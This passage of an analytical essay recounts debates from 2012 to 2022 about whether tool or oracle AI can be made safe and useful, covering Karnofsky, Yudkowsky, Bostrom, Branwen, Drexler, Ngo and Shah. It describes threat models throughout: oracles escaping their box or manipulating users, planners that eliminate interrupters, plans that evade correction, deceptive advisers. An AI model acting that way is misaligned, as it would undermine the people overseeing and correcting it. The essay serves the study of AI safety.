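Karnofsky replied that he had chosen AIXI only because it was precisely defined. He admitted that the difficulties Yudkowsky raised sounded very hard in the abstract, but said that software developers overcome them all the time. Google Maps has limited inputs and doesn't think like a person, yet it predicts journeys well and shows its results in a form that people understand. Yudkowsky objected that Google Maps is far less complex than a brain. He instead compared AGI with the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict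 film ratings. That entry blended 107 algorithms, and its recommendations were much harder to explain. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good interfaces for understanding them.

Neither Karnofsky nor Yudkowsky had much evidence about how well people would understand an AGI. Yudkowsky also wanted parts of a Friendly AI to remain understandable to its programmers. He expected this to account for perhaps 30% of the difficulty of building one, and said his plans might fail because of it. Karnofsky asked for examples of existing software that developers had to prove safe before running, because building and testing it as a tool hadn't worked. A commenter suggested cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation software. Karnofsky later concluded that he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions about a technology whose details nobody knew, and he saw no clear way to resolve their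 disagreement.

### Whether the Institute had missed something obvious

Karnofsky had also complained that the Institute published almost nothing about tools. Yudkowsky answered that experts had proposed many different "obvious" solutions and that tool AI was rarely among them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wanted to merge humans with AI, while the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted AI that valued a certain kind of complexity. The leading AI textbook included three and a half pages on Friendly AI and AI risk that didn't mention tools as a solution.

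Commenters replied that the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins considered tool AI the most likely approach, and that Terry Winograd, Roger Schank and Douglas Lenat had found it obvious. One commenter added that few researchers had found Friendly AI obvious either, yet the Institute had studied it. Yudkowsky's answer helps against the charge of negligence, but the popularity of tool AI doesn't affect whether it would be safe, and he granted that tool AI might be the right suggestion.

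Yudkowsky was more persuasive about what software normally does. Karnofsky expected AGI to start out as a tool because most software makes suggestions to people. But a computer reallocates its memory without human approval, and a trading program that buys and sells within microseconds leaves no time for a human to approve each trade. Yudkowsky thought that human advice is usually too slow or adds too little. A commenter calculated that if a person takes up 10% of the time in a process, even an infinitely fast machine can make the whole process at most ten times faster unless the person is removed.

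### Work for specialists

Yudkowsky concluded that choosing between a tool and an agent was a job for specialists in Friendly AI. They would have to work out how much safer an AI becomes if it doesn't modify itself, or if a person must approve its plans. He had thought a lot about what human approval achieves but admitted he hadn't made much progress in stating it precisely, so it remains possible that approval achieves quite a lot.

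Muehlhauser made the same case in his own reply in July 2012 and the discussion that followed. He said people had the impression that the Institute was set on building a self-improving agent to carry out humanity's idealised wishes, but that this was only one approach under consideration. He also maintained that Karnofsky's objection to launching a Friendly AI depended on his argument for tools. In the text reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1*, Karnofsky says he has argued only that Friendliness theory can achieve "at best only a limited reduction" in the probability of a bad outcome, then turns to tools as something with more potential. This gives some support to Muehlhauser's reading, because a limited reduction is still worth having if nothing else works better.

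Karnofsky took the argument about specialists as a defence of the Institute that would apply even if tools were the best approach, but he didn't think it succeeded. He thought building a tool would be much like ordinary software development, with safety depending mainly on how careful and competent the developers were, and he couldn't see what an outside team of Friendliness specialists would add. If the Institute wanted support for its broader work instead, he thought it would have to be a more impressive organisation. His reply is reasonable as a view about where to give money, but it assumes that ordinary development will be good enough for AGI, which Yudkowsky denied.

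Yudkowsky also challenged Karnofsky's estimate of a more than 90% chance of disaster even after a hundred experts had checked a Friendly AI. He asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that all of them would miss something. He argued that human wishes are complicated, but not infinitely so. With two hundred years and no penalty for wrong guesses, he would have been "pretty relaxed about the outcome". In the comments he compared Karnofsky to someone 90% sure that the first space shuttle would explode on the launch pad, merely because it was big and new.

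A commenter suggested judging the risk by carefully checked software, such as NASA's rocket code, rather than by ordinary programs. Someone replied that NASA tests its code thoroughly in simulations. Experts normally find the faults in a complex program by running it, and one commenter objected that there might be no second chance with an AI of this kind. So in 2012 some of Yudkowsky's critics were raising with him the problem that is now described in the difficulty premise as the first critical try.

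### Weak tools and strong ones

Several commenters said that Yudkowsky had attacked only the most powerful tools. One argued that his objections don't apply to Google Maps, because it doesn't model its users or try to influence them. That is true, but Karnofsky was proposing something much more powerful, and Yudkowsky was right to answer that proposal. Karnofsky had told Tallinn that his tool was not necessarily narrow, and Tallinn then assumed an AI better than the best human teams at every intellectual task.

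Yudkowsky had a weaker reply to Karnofsky's other suggestion, that specialised tools might help people prepare for AGI. He discussed an AI that could do philosophy and argued, much as he had in 2008, that an AI able to replace Friendly AI researchers would have to solve the whole problem. This argument doesn't rule out a weaker AI that helps the researchers with part of their work.

In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky argued that limiting an AI to advice does not remove the alignment problem. He did not argue that every safe AI is useless or try to work out how capable a tool must be to protect the world, and he allowed that a planning oracle might be the best design.

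Some of the comments came closer to the later argument. One commenter noted that a Friendly agent could deal with reckless AI projects itself, while a friendly tool could only advise people how to stop them, perhaps too slowly. Another claimed that the only reason to build an AI is to make something smarter than its makers, so no rule they devised could contain it. Someone replied that an AI as smart as a German Shepherd would have plenty of valuable uses, and so would one as smart as their own mother, who couldn't program a next-generation AI or trick a sceptical humanity into doing her bidding. The commenter who had made the claim admitted that it was "over-reaching".

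## Oracles, tools and agents after the debate, 2013 to 2019

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued in 2012 about whether advice from a very capable AI would be safe. Bostrom took up the same question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and his answer depends more than theirs on how capable the AI is.

### Bostrom's four types

Bostrom divides advanced AI into four types, which he calls castes. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own initiative to pursue broad and perhaps very long-term aims. A tool is "a system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", according to the definition that a member of an online reading group quotes in *Superintelligence 16*.

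Bostrom thought oracles had real advantages, because people can box them fairly easily and can sometimes check an answer they could never have found. It is very hard to find the prime factors of a huge number, for instance, but easy to multiply them to check the answer. But an oracle might revise its idea of what counts as staying in the box as it learns more about the world. It might also steer its users towards easy questions, or simplify the world to make it easier to predict. Even an oracle that works perfectly gives enormous power to whoever controls it, as Karnofsky had already told Tallinn.

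His argument about tools starts from how people write ordinary software. A programmer usually works out how to do the task and writes down the steps. With better AI, the programmer could specify only a formal test of success and leave the AI to search for something that passes it. A strong search can find solutions nobody had in mind, and one of them may pass the test and still be disastrous because the test left something out.

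The search itself could also become dangerous. A sophisticated program will plan how to search, including which areas to try first, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. Suppose it needs a plan with a 99% chance of finding a solution within a month. Having more computers would make success more likely, and so would making sure nobody can interrupt it. In Bostrom's example, the plan begins by acquiring computing resources and eliminating potential interrupters, such as human beings. The requirement to finish on time leads to the same intermediate aims that he expects of agents, even though nobody gave the program an aim in the outside world.

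The search can do harm directly only if the program can carry out its plan. On a fixed computer with no outside connections, the program could perhaps only print the plan. A disastrous solution can do harm even then, because a person who trusts the answer may carry it out. *Tools want to become agents* adds a reason to expect such answers. A good plan makes the best use of the user's resources, which include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let the AI act.

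Members of the reading group disagreed about how much of this applies to real software. One said he could pause a general-purpose constraint solver mid-search and predict its next steps exactly, though he could hardly predict the final result. He thought only opaque searches, such as those that use neural networks, could produce an internal agent. That was more reassuring then than it is now, since the most capable AI systems are neural networks. Another member proposed giving the AI a fixed energy budget and checking random parts of the record of its computation, so that it could not predict which parts would be checked. Someone asked whether people could still spot deception in such a record as tasks became more complex, and the proposer agreed that this was an open question.

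Bostrom says that software starts to find dangerous plans once it is capable enough. He also says that tools may need extremely powerful search and planning to be versatile enough to replace superintelligent agents. His argument is closer to the later claim about useful and lethal AI than anything in Yudkowsky's 2012 reply, because in it the same ability makes a tool useful and dangerous. But Bostrom is asking what it would take to replace a superintelligent agent, so his argument, like Yudkowsky's, does not rule out a much weaker tool that only assists people.

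### Branwen: why people would not stay with tools

Even if a tool were perfectly safe, people might prefer an agent. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would be more intelligent than tools and would outcompete them economically.

Yudkowsky had already pointed out that human approval is slow. The economic case adds that, as AI gets faster, a firm that waits for approval falls further behind rivals that don't. Suppose an AI takes a minute to work out an investment decision and a person takes another minute to approve it. A firm that skips the approval decides twice as fast. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the cautious firm needs 66 seconds and its rival needs 6, so the rival is 11 times as fast. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the rival is 101 times as fast, because the cautious firm spends almost all its time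 waiting for approval.

People may also stop adding anything useful to a computer's decisions. In "advanced chess", where players use chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they chose among moves that the computer suggested. Branwen says that from around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Branwen accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, or even stop it in places, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

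The technical case is more original. Branwen argues that a system learns better if it can choose what to learn from and what to compute. For example, a program might have to find the melting point of a material, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, using tests that show only whether a sample melts at one temperature. If somebody picks the temperatures at random, the program will need roughly a thousand tests to locate the melting point to within about a degree. If the program picks them itself, it can test 500 first, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. After ten tests the range is about 0.98 degrees wide (1,000/2¹⁰). In general, the number of tests needed for an error of ε is proportional to 1/ε with the random method and to log(1/ε) with the halving method. Branwen cites a result of this form from research on active learning, in which a program chooses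 its own training examples.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a larger example. It first learned to predict moves in human games, which Branwen regards as training a tool. It then played against itself, explored positions that no human game contained, and went from professional to superhuman strength.

Branwen also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose only to report its conclusions, so it can match the tool, and it can do better when acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also compares only performance, so it can't show that the extra performance is worth the risk.

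Branwen's broad use of "action" weakens the technical case. It covers both a program that chooses which part of a picture to examine and a self-driving car. The melting-point program would be just as efficient if it displayed each temperature and a technician ran the test. Karnofsky had suggested this when he said a tool could ask for data. AlphaGo needed freedom to act only on a simulated board, and the finished program could have just displayed its moves. These examples show that letting a system make choices helps it learn, but not that it has to act on the world without supervision.

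Branwen replies that there is no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment, and illustrates this with Karnofsky's own example of a tool, Google Maps. The service gives directions, drivers follow them, traffic changes, and data about the new traffic goes back to Google. Google presumably also tests different versions of the service to increase its use. Branwen suggests that the whole system looks like an agent whose reward is website traffic and advertising revenue. This description is a little strained, since people at Google make many of the decisions, but it shows that a tool can continue to have effects after it displays an answer.

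The economic case matters more to the larger argument than which kind of AI is cleverer. A tool that waits for approval may need to be much more capable to keep up with reckless projects that use agents, though its slowness matters less if it only assists researchers. One member of the reading group thought the world might need tools for only ten years or so, so they would not have to stay competitive forever.

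### Drexler: general ability without a general agent

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) challenged the assumption behind both arguments, that the most capable AI would be a single system. Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a model called comprehensive AI services. A service performs a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. His main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need to know a lot of history, psychology and engineering, but it would use this knowledge only to turn one text into another.

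Since nobody can write a service for every task in advance, one service has to be developing new ones. A person describes a need, and some services interpret the request while others design a system, test it and monitor it in use. AI research is also a collection of tasks, so developers can automate it piece by piece and use the improved components to speed up further research. Drexler thought this could produce an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI, without any system rewriting itself.

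He also separates learning from competence. Developers can train a system with experience from millions of users, then release a version that no longer learns. This answers part of Branwen's technical case, because a system can benefit from exploration during development without exploring after release.

Drexler also has an answer to the 2012 worry that an adviser would manipulate its user, which is to score the adviser on the result its advice would have if the user accepted it. Suppose treatment A is worth 100 to a patient who takes it and treatment B is worth 60. The patient has a 50% chance of accepting A and a 90% chance of accepting B, and gets nothing from a treatment they refuse. An adviser that maximises actual results will recommend B, because 0.9 × 60 is 54 and 0.5 × 100 is 50. It could do even better by exaggerating the benefits of A. An adviser scored Drexler's way will recommend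 A and has no reason to exaggerate, because the patient's chance of accepting doesn't affect its score.

This removes one incentive to deceive, but the adviser could still recommend a terrible treatment if the score is wrong. Drexler acknowledges that avoiding such options depends on how well the system assesses them. He also expects that companies competing for customers may favour systems that tell people what they want to hear.

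He distinguishes tactics from strategy when discussing the pressure to remove people from decisions. He agrees that machines will take over missile guidance and financial trading because speed decides the outcome. But he points out that the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades while planning for very fast responses. If an AI can make excellent strategic decisions, it can instead offer a leader several excellent options, and choosing among them need not take long.

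Drexler's services are not passively safe as a group. He says they could build dangerous agents, help people who want to do harm, or begin to behave like an agent through their interactions. He thinks somebody will probably build an AGI agent unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that by then people will have used superintelligent services to prepare strong defences. This gives him an answer to how limited AI could protect the world, but he limits each system's task, and the combined abilities of the services could be far above the lethal level.

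### Objections to the services model

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed the model with Drexler several times before writing *Comments on CAIS*. He found it plausible that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. His main objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

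Ngo gave the essay he was writing as an example of a task that is hard to divide among services. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He couldn't see how a service for understanding ideas would pass all this to a service for writing essays. Many services would also need the same mental skills, so it might be more efficient to put those skills in one system that learns new tasks quickly.

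He also doubted that people would keep strategic control. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on the AI's advice, the company has no reason to keep one, and may give the combined system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, summarized the report under the same title, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He agreed with Drexler that services would come first but expected a unified agent to do better at most tasks once people could build one. He expected this because, in deep learning, training one network on a whole task had repeatedly beaten systems that people had divided into parts.

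In the comments, Wei Dai asked why anyone should expect a long period to prepare defences, since somebody could hire the same services to build an AGI as soon as the services became available. Shah thought Drexler would answer that this AGI would not be much more capable than the services already in use. Wei Dai objected that the world would then need no special defences against AGI.

He then raised essentially Bostrom's worry about search. Suppose someone asks a bounded planning service for a plan to cure cancer and removes the part that makes plans suitable for human review. He saw no reason why the limits on the service would stop it from returning a plan that causes human extinction. Shah replied that the dangerous aims would then belong to the plan, not the service. He felt this made the problem easier to find and fix, but said he couldn't really explain why. He later agreed that Drexler's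 arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

Shah's reply has some value if people examine the plan, since a written plan is easier to stop than an agent already at work. But Wei Dai had described somebody who skips the examination to save time, and the services model does not prevent this.

### Did AI become tools or agents?

For a few years, large language models seemed to have settled the matter in an unexpected way. Some people looking back in 2023 thought both sides in 2012 had been fairly wrong, because the models were much more general than supporters of tool AI had predicted but were hardly agents, since they mostly answered a request and stopped. Others replied that developers were already heading towards agents, and one said he would admit he had been very wrong if the leading systems were still basically autocomplete five years later.

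Drexler's forecast was partly right. A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* wrote that GPT-4 was more unified than Drexler's report would have led people to expect, and thought Yudkowsky's views from 2017 were looking "more prophetic". Drexler had imagined many specialised systems, but companies trained one large model and used it for many tasks. However, they usually trained a model and then released a fixed version, as he had described. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he still presented general intelligence as something a flexible system of services could have.

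*LLMs as a planning overhang*, from 2024, says that language models used as tools are very useful and largely harmless, but predicts that people will make agents anyway. That prediction was right. By 2026 the leading systems could carry out long tasks without a person approving every step, and "autocomplete" was no longer a fair description of them. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say, much as Branwen had, that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it. They add that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. Programmers could also turn a language model into an agent with a simple loop, much like Tallinn's "master program" of 2011.

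Karnofsky was right that very general AI could first appear as something that answers questions, and that it wouldn't need to begin by rewriting its own code. He was also largely right that companies could build it through something like ordinary software development, without a theory of Friendliness. He had expected tools to be the normal form of AGI, but they were only a stage on the way to agents. Yudkowsky was right that people would often find human approval too slow or not worth the trouble. He had also said that an oracle and an agent would be similar inside, which fits how easily developers turned one into the other. The question-answering models of 2023 were too weak to test his further claim that a superhuman oracle would need specialists to make it safe.

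## How usefulness entered the argument, 2015 to 2021

In 2012 Karnofsky offered Google Maps as a model of safe AI, and Yudkowsky objected that limited AI was less safe than it sounded. From 2015 Yudkowsky wrote about alignment on Arbital, a website of reference articles. Arbital's *Pivotal act* lists Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it as things that are absolutely safe but can't save the world. Yudkowsky was now also asking what anyone could achieve with a limited AI that really was safe.

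### What counts as pivotal

Arbital defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Researchers use the term for something that settles the future in humanity's favour or makes a good outcome far more likely. Until November 2021 the definition also included disasters, so an AI destroying the world counted as a "pivotal event". An editor then restricted the term to good outcomes, with Yudkowsky's agreement. People who ask how hard a pivotal act would be almost always mean a beneficial one.

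The definition is deliberately strict so that people can't defend a favourite project by saying it might help somehow. Arbital gives the example of an oracle that only proves theorems chosen in advance. A simple program checks each proof and then discards it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. Even a hostile AI could do little harm through such a narrow channel, but there is no obvious way to save the world by learning that certain theorems are provable. The oracle might advance mathematics, which might help with alignment, but other AI projects would still be dangerous.

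The same article compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck with a few aces, which stand for superintelligences. Dealing continues until an ace appears, and a red ace is a good outcome while a black one is a disaster. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while one that raises it from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. Asking whether a card is pivotal may be a good way to choose between research projects, but it can mislead people about what many projects could do together. Eighty cards worth one percentage point each would also raise the chance from 10% to 90%, though none of them is pivotal.

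A pivotal act doesn't have to stop other projects directly. In another of Arbital's examples, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the scans at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, but three months would give each of them 2,500 years to work on it. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a post from 2022, criticises people who stretch the term to cover things that delay AGI for a few years or decades. But a long enough delay would also give researchers more time to work, so the disagreement is partly about how much time is enough.

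### One limited job

The Singularity Institute had once hoped to launch a Friendly AI that would look after everything. By March 2016, MIRI and related organisations were becoming more interested in a less ambitious design, the task-based AGI, according to *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016). A task-based AGI, which Bostrom calls a genie, follows a series of human orders and can complete each one with limited effort and resources. For example, it should be able to paint all cars pink without going on to fill the universe with pink cars.

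Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons why a task AGI might be easier to build than a sovereign. The AI could ask its users what they meant before and during a task. Its makers could keep it no more powerful than the task required, and they wouldn't have to give it a complete description of human values. The article counts an oracle as one kind of task AGI. Another kind would know a lot about engineering but wouldn't model human minds in detail. All this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult" and still leave the AI powerful enough for a pivotal act.

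Usefulness entered the argument as a design requirement. According to Arbital, the central question about limited AI is which pivotal act it could perform without the most dangerous abilities. The article does not claim that no such act exists. If a reader found a clever way to save the world with a theorem-proving oracle, MIRI would make that oracle a research priority.

Yudkowsky's strawberry task measures how much alignment such an act would need. The AI has to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to their cells, though not their molecules, without harmful side effects. Nobody can copy a strawberry cell by cell, so the AI would have to invent and operate very powerful technology. The order is simple and involves hardly any human values. The hard part is getting a system that powerful to do one thing and then stop. An AI that cared only about matching strawberries might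 go on gathering resources to check that they match, like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips.

People at MIRI thought that aligning an AI for the strawberry task would be much easier than aligning it to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that does what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. They hoped to use an AI aligned well enough for the strawberry task to keep anyone from destroying the world, then take as long as they needed to work on human values. One critic suspected that coherent extrapolated volition was the easier target, because what an agent wants may be quite a natural concept to specify.

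Another critic, apparently Christiano, questioned how useful a task AGI would be. In comments on Arbital, he pointed out that waiting for human decisions would take much longer if people needed advice from other AIs that were also waiting for human decisions. If each decision depended on three others, and each of those on three more, people would have 243 decisions to make at the fifth level. He preferred an AI that predicts what its user would say and asks only occasionally. Yudkowsky thought it would be much easier to get an AI to make a burrito with few side effects than to get it to predict everything people would think about the burrito's effects on society.

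### Three months to two years

In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky debated alignment in a private chat, with Soares as moderator, and MIRI later published the transcript. In the best case Yudkowsky could imagine, only a few groups have AGI at first, and they choose not to make it powerful enough to destroy the world. After three months to two years, too many others have it, and one of them is less careful. He argued that somebody would have to use AGI to prevent this before it happened. He thought this must require superintelligence, because otherwise people could already do it, and he knew of no way they could.

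His example was to build self-replicating microscopic machines and use them only to melt all GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run AI. He wasn't proposing to do this, because using such machines in the open world would require a great deal of alignment work. He said he had an easier plan in mind but didn't name it. He chose the GPU example because he thought it needed about the right amount of power and was about as politically unacceptable as his actual plan.

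That month Yudkowsky also took questions from anonymous invitees. One of them suggested that nobody wants an unaligned AGI, so a few cooperating projects might prevent the disaster. Yudkowsky answered that many developers would happily build one, because they would find it exciting or profitable and wouldn't expect it to destroy the world. He pictured DeepMind building AGI first and perhaps Anthropic a year later, followed by Facebook, home hobbyists and intelligence agencies with stolen code. In his view, even several major governments couldn't stop this unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

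On this view, the only use of AI that would save anyone was to stop the next group. Yudkowsky thought an AI capable of that would be too hard to align in the two years available. When someone suggested using public fear to slow every project down, he asked what the point of a delay of three months or two years would be if everyone died at the end.

### Ngo's case for AI that doesn't seek power

Ngo agreed that aligning arbitrarily capable AI seemed very hard. He was more hopeful because he expected weaker AIs to do much of the work first, and his preferred pivotal act was a breakthrough in alignment research. Human evolution rewarded seeking power and barely rewarded doing science. Developers could instead train an AI by rewarding science much more than seeking power, so he expected AIs to understand the world far better than people do before they became dangerous. GPT-3, OpenAI's language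 model of 2020, could already do many reasoning tasks but lost track of what it was doing over longer stretches.

Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He thought people might build a superhuman theorem prover from memorised patterns and a search procedure, without it becoming an agent. If aliens promised to save the world in return for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers, he could see a plausible way for humanity to survive. He also thought that an AI about as clever as a village idiot, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, though he was more worried about one as clever as Einstein.

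Alignment research differs from proving a theorem because it requires forming hypotheses about the real world and planning experiments. Yudkowsky thought that an AI solving alignment would also have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, which he considered more dangerous than designing the machines that melt GPUs. He argued by analogy that you can't train a system to drive red cars very well and expect it to be unable to drive blue ones.

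Ngo next suggested an AI that makes better plans than any human but only writes them down. Yudkowsky asked why that would be safer. If a superintelligence designs a microscopic machine, it makes no obvious difference whether the AI sends the DNA sequence to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email.

Ngo then described a planner that takes a hypothetical situation and a goal and returns a plan that would work in that situation, without trying to achieve anything in its own. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system was possible and would be noticeably less dangerous, though he doubted that ordinary training would produce it. The system would still be dangerous, because a user could describe the real world to it. He called it one line of code away from the AI that everyone feared. Tallinn had made a similar point about the "master program" in 2011.

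### Why the search is dangerous

To explain why it mattered so little who carried out the plan, Yudkowsky asked people to imagine a broken time machine that produces whatever outputs will lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no mind, but it will produce those outputs even if they kill the people standing beside it. He argued that a powerful search for plans is dangerous for the same reason, even if nothing inside it resembles a desire.

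Soares applied this to the plan itself. Suppose you have a business plan that will make you rich almost whatever happens. It must include ways to deal with competitors and recover from surprises. A plan that can get around so many obstacles will also tend to get around people who try to change or stop it, unless it includes an exception for them. Soares thought this exception was a large part of what makes alignment hard, because the plan must still correct for every other kind of interference.

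Ngo asked whether training could produce an AI that spent 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI designing microscopic machines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators, and that for the AI to be safe, the share would have to be so small that it never completed the thought.

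Ngo also suggested limiting the AI's output to a short description of a plan. Yudkowsky had said earlier that if a rock could save the world, "I can build you a very safe rock." He responded to Ngo's suggestion with a one-line program that prints a message telling Ngo to go and save the world. The program is safe because it leaves all the work to Ngo.

Two of Ngo's other suggestions depended more on politics. AI might help monitor AGI projects well enough for the United States and China to work together without suspecting each other of racing in secret. It might also produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs that would frighten world leaders into slowing AI down. Yudkowsky thought monitoring was either politically impossible or possible only at levels too weak to work. He equated producing such arguments with superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst thing to try to align.

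That last reply overlooks that a demonstration can persuade people by showing them something true that they can check, whereas manipulation doesn't depend on the truth. Ngo preferred to discuss how minds work rather than geopolitics, so the debate did not settle whether a fairly weak AI could help in this way.

Scott Alexander, who retells the debate on his blog Astral Codex Ten, also makes rivals central to the argument. In his account, a safe tool is not enough, because it would also have to stop everyone else from building agents. Drexler's case for tools had once convinced him, but Yudkowsky's reply changed his mind.

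Alexander illustrates the reply with an imaginary GPT that can complete any text perfectly. It could write a paper that solves alignment, but it could also predict exactly what a malevolent superintelligence would do next, so it must contain an accurate model of one. He concedes that this is less bad than many other cases, because the GPT isn't trying to connect that model to the world.

His account is less reliable on Ngo's own position. He presents Ngo as largely defending specialised tools such as chess engines, but Ngo told Shah that he would not call the systems he had in mind "narrow", since they included oracles with general intelligence.

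### Shah's summary and Yudkowsky's corrections

In November 2021 Shah sent both men a summary of the debate, which he planned to publish in his newsletter, and then discussed it with Yudkowsky. As Shah understood the argument, AI will keep improving until either it destroys the world or somebody uses it for a pivotal act. Both outcomes require plans that anticipate obstacles and find ways around them. Developers select AIs for impressive results, which favours this kind of planning but doesn't determine the AI's goals. Most goals give an AI a reason to seek power.

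Yudkowsky objected to Shah's phrase "main argument", because he had chosen his answers to suit Ngo's questions. More importantly, he corrected Shah's statement that he found it plausible, though unlikely, that narrow AI could do alignment research better than people. Yudkowsky said that this was not plausible at all, and that such an AI would be dangerous because of the work it was doing, however it did it. He said that asking for a system weak enough to be safe but strong enough to save the world was almost always like asking for "nonwet water".

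Here Yudkowsky clearly states that the useful level is at least as high as the lethal level, which goes well beyond anything he had written in 2012. He made the same argument about AI plans that people carry out themselves. He said that having people carry out a plan does not make it significantly safer if the plan is powerful enough to save the world, and that an AI whose plans are less powerful than that is effectively useless.

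Shah agreed that high-impact plans require dangerous reasoning and that people will eventually build AI that can produce such plans. But he thought precautions like Ngo's would raise the level of intelligence at which AI becomes lethal. When people carry out an AI's plan themselves, the plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for them to foresee its results. Shah thought there was a real chance that such precautions would keep AI safe up to the level of intelligence needed for a pivotal act.

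He also saw a real chance that AI would have good enough goals without much alignment work, contrary to the difficulty premise, and he expected some coordination against the riskiest projects. He wished that Ngo and Yudkowsky had spent more time on whether narrow AI could do alignment research. He expected AI's reasoning to deepen gradually, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. Gradual improvement would leave more time when AIs make better plans than people do but people can still understand those plans.

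Yudkowsky suspected that this kind of optimism depends on staying vague. The optimist pictures a helpful AGI handing over complete recipes for microscopic factories when the question is how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when the question is how safe it is. Anyone who thinks AI can be both useful and safe should be able to name a task and describe what the AI does. But the same demand applies to Yudkowsky, who had a pivotal act in mind and didn't say what it was, so nobody else could check how powerful an AI it would need.

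### Does a useful plan have to be dangerous?

Yudkowsky and Soares make a strong case that a plan able to force a particular outcome on the world is dangerous if it has the wrong goal. Their conclusion that no useful plan is safe also requires every useful plan to be of this kind. Yudkowsky argues this on the grounds that people would already be carrying out any plan simple enough for them to come up with. But a plan can be much harder to find than to check, as in Bostrom's example of finding a number's prime factors. People may also know what to do but lack the labour, which an AI no cleverer than they are could supply.

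AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is a reason to be cautious about saying which tasks need a superintelligence. In 2008 Yudkowsky said that superintelligences would be able to solve protein folding on the way to building microscopic machines. AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem with general intelligence far below human level, and he admitted to Ngo that he could not have predicted this.

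He added that if designing the machines were the same kind of problem as folding proteins, people could perhaps do it safely with AlphaFold 3. He didn't think it was, but he considered an AI that could design the machines without ever understanding people to be one of the more plausible miracles.

Yudkowsky did not claim that a safe and useful AI was impossible in principle. He said that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. But he thought the first designs developers found would be unsafe, and that developers wouldn't have time to find better ones before somebody else destroyed the world.

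How capable a safe AI must be to help therefore depends on how long researchers have before a rival's reckless project succeeds. In a crude model, the AI must speed up alignment research by at least the number of years the work would take at today's pace, divided by the number of years available. If the work would take 20 years and researchers have three months, the AI must make them 80 times as fast. If they have two years, it must make them 10 times as fast, and if they have ten years, it only has to double their speed. The model is crude because some of the research may be impossible without a dangerous AI to study.

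It also shows the risk of judging each proposal by itself. With R still at 20, an AI that triples the speed of research provides the equivalent of only six years' work in two years. Extending the two years to ten without using AI provides only ten years' work. Doing both provides thirty, which is more than R. Yudkowsky rejected delay because it wouldn't solve alignment, and weak AI because it wouldn't stop the next project.

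He had reasons to doubt the combination. He knew of no way to slow competitors by more than a couple of years, and he mostly expected less than five years to pass between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that could destroy the world. If he was right about both, a weak AI would have little time to help. But these are forecasts about companies, governments and the pace of research, and his argument about search doesn't support them.

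## AGI Ruin: the argument as stated in June 2022

By the end of 2021 Yudkowsky had made most of his case in chats and comments, usually in response to other people's proposals. In June 2022 he collected it in a LessWrong post, *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022). He had tried several times to write a well-organised version and failed, so he published a "poorly organized list of individual rants". The list has 43 numbered points in three sections. He argues in points 1 to 9 that somebody has to align a very powerful AI, and quickly, and in points 10 to 36 that nobody knows how. The last seven points are about the field of AI safety, where he thinks most people choose problems on which they can appear to succeed.

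He assumes orthogonality and instrumental convergence without arguing for either. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a restatement from 2023, begins with more general claims because the list concentrates on open technical problems. One is that an AI able to do science will probably far outperform humans immediately or soon after it gains that ability.

### What would count as success

Yudkowsky asks only for a less than 50% chance that the AGI kills more than a billion people while doing the necessary task. He thinks nearly all the difficulty is in making it less than nearly certain that everyone dies, and that a group able to do this could probably get the risk under 5% with slightly more effort. He doesn't defend the 5% estimate, which implies that alignment either fails completely or almost works. A reader who expects many partial failures has no reason to accept it.

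As in 2021, Yudkowsky says the difficulties can all be overcome in principle. He thinks ordinary science would solve them given a hundred years and unlimited retries, and that people with his imagined textbook from the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

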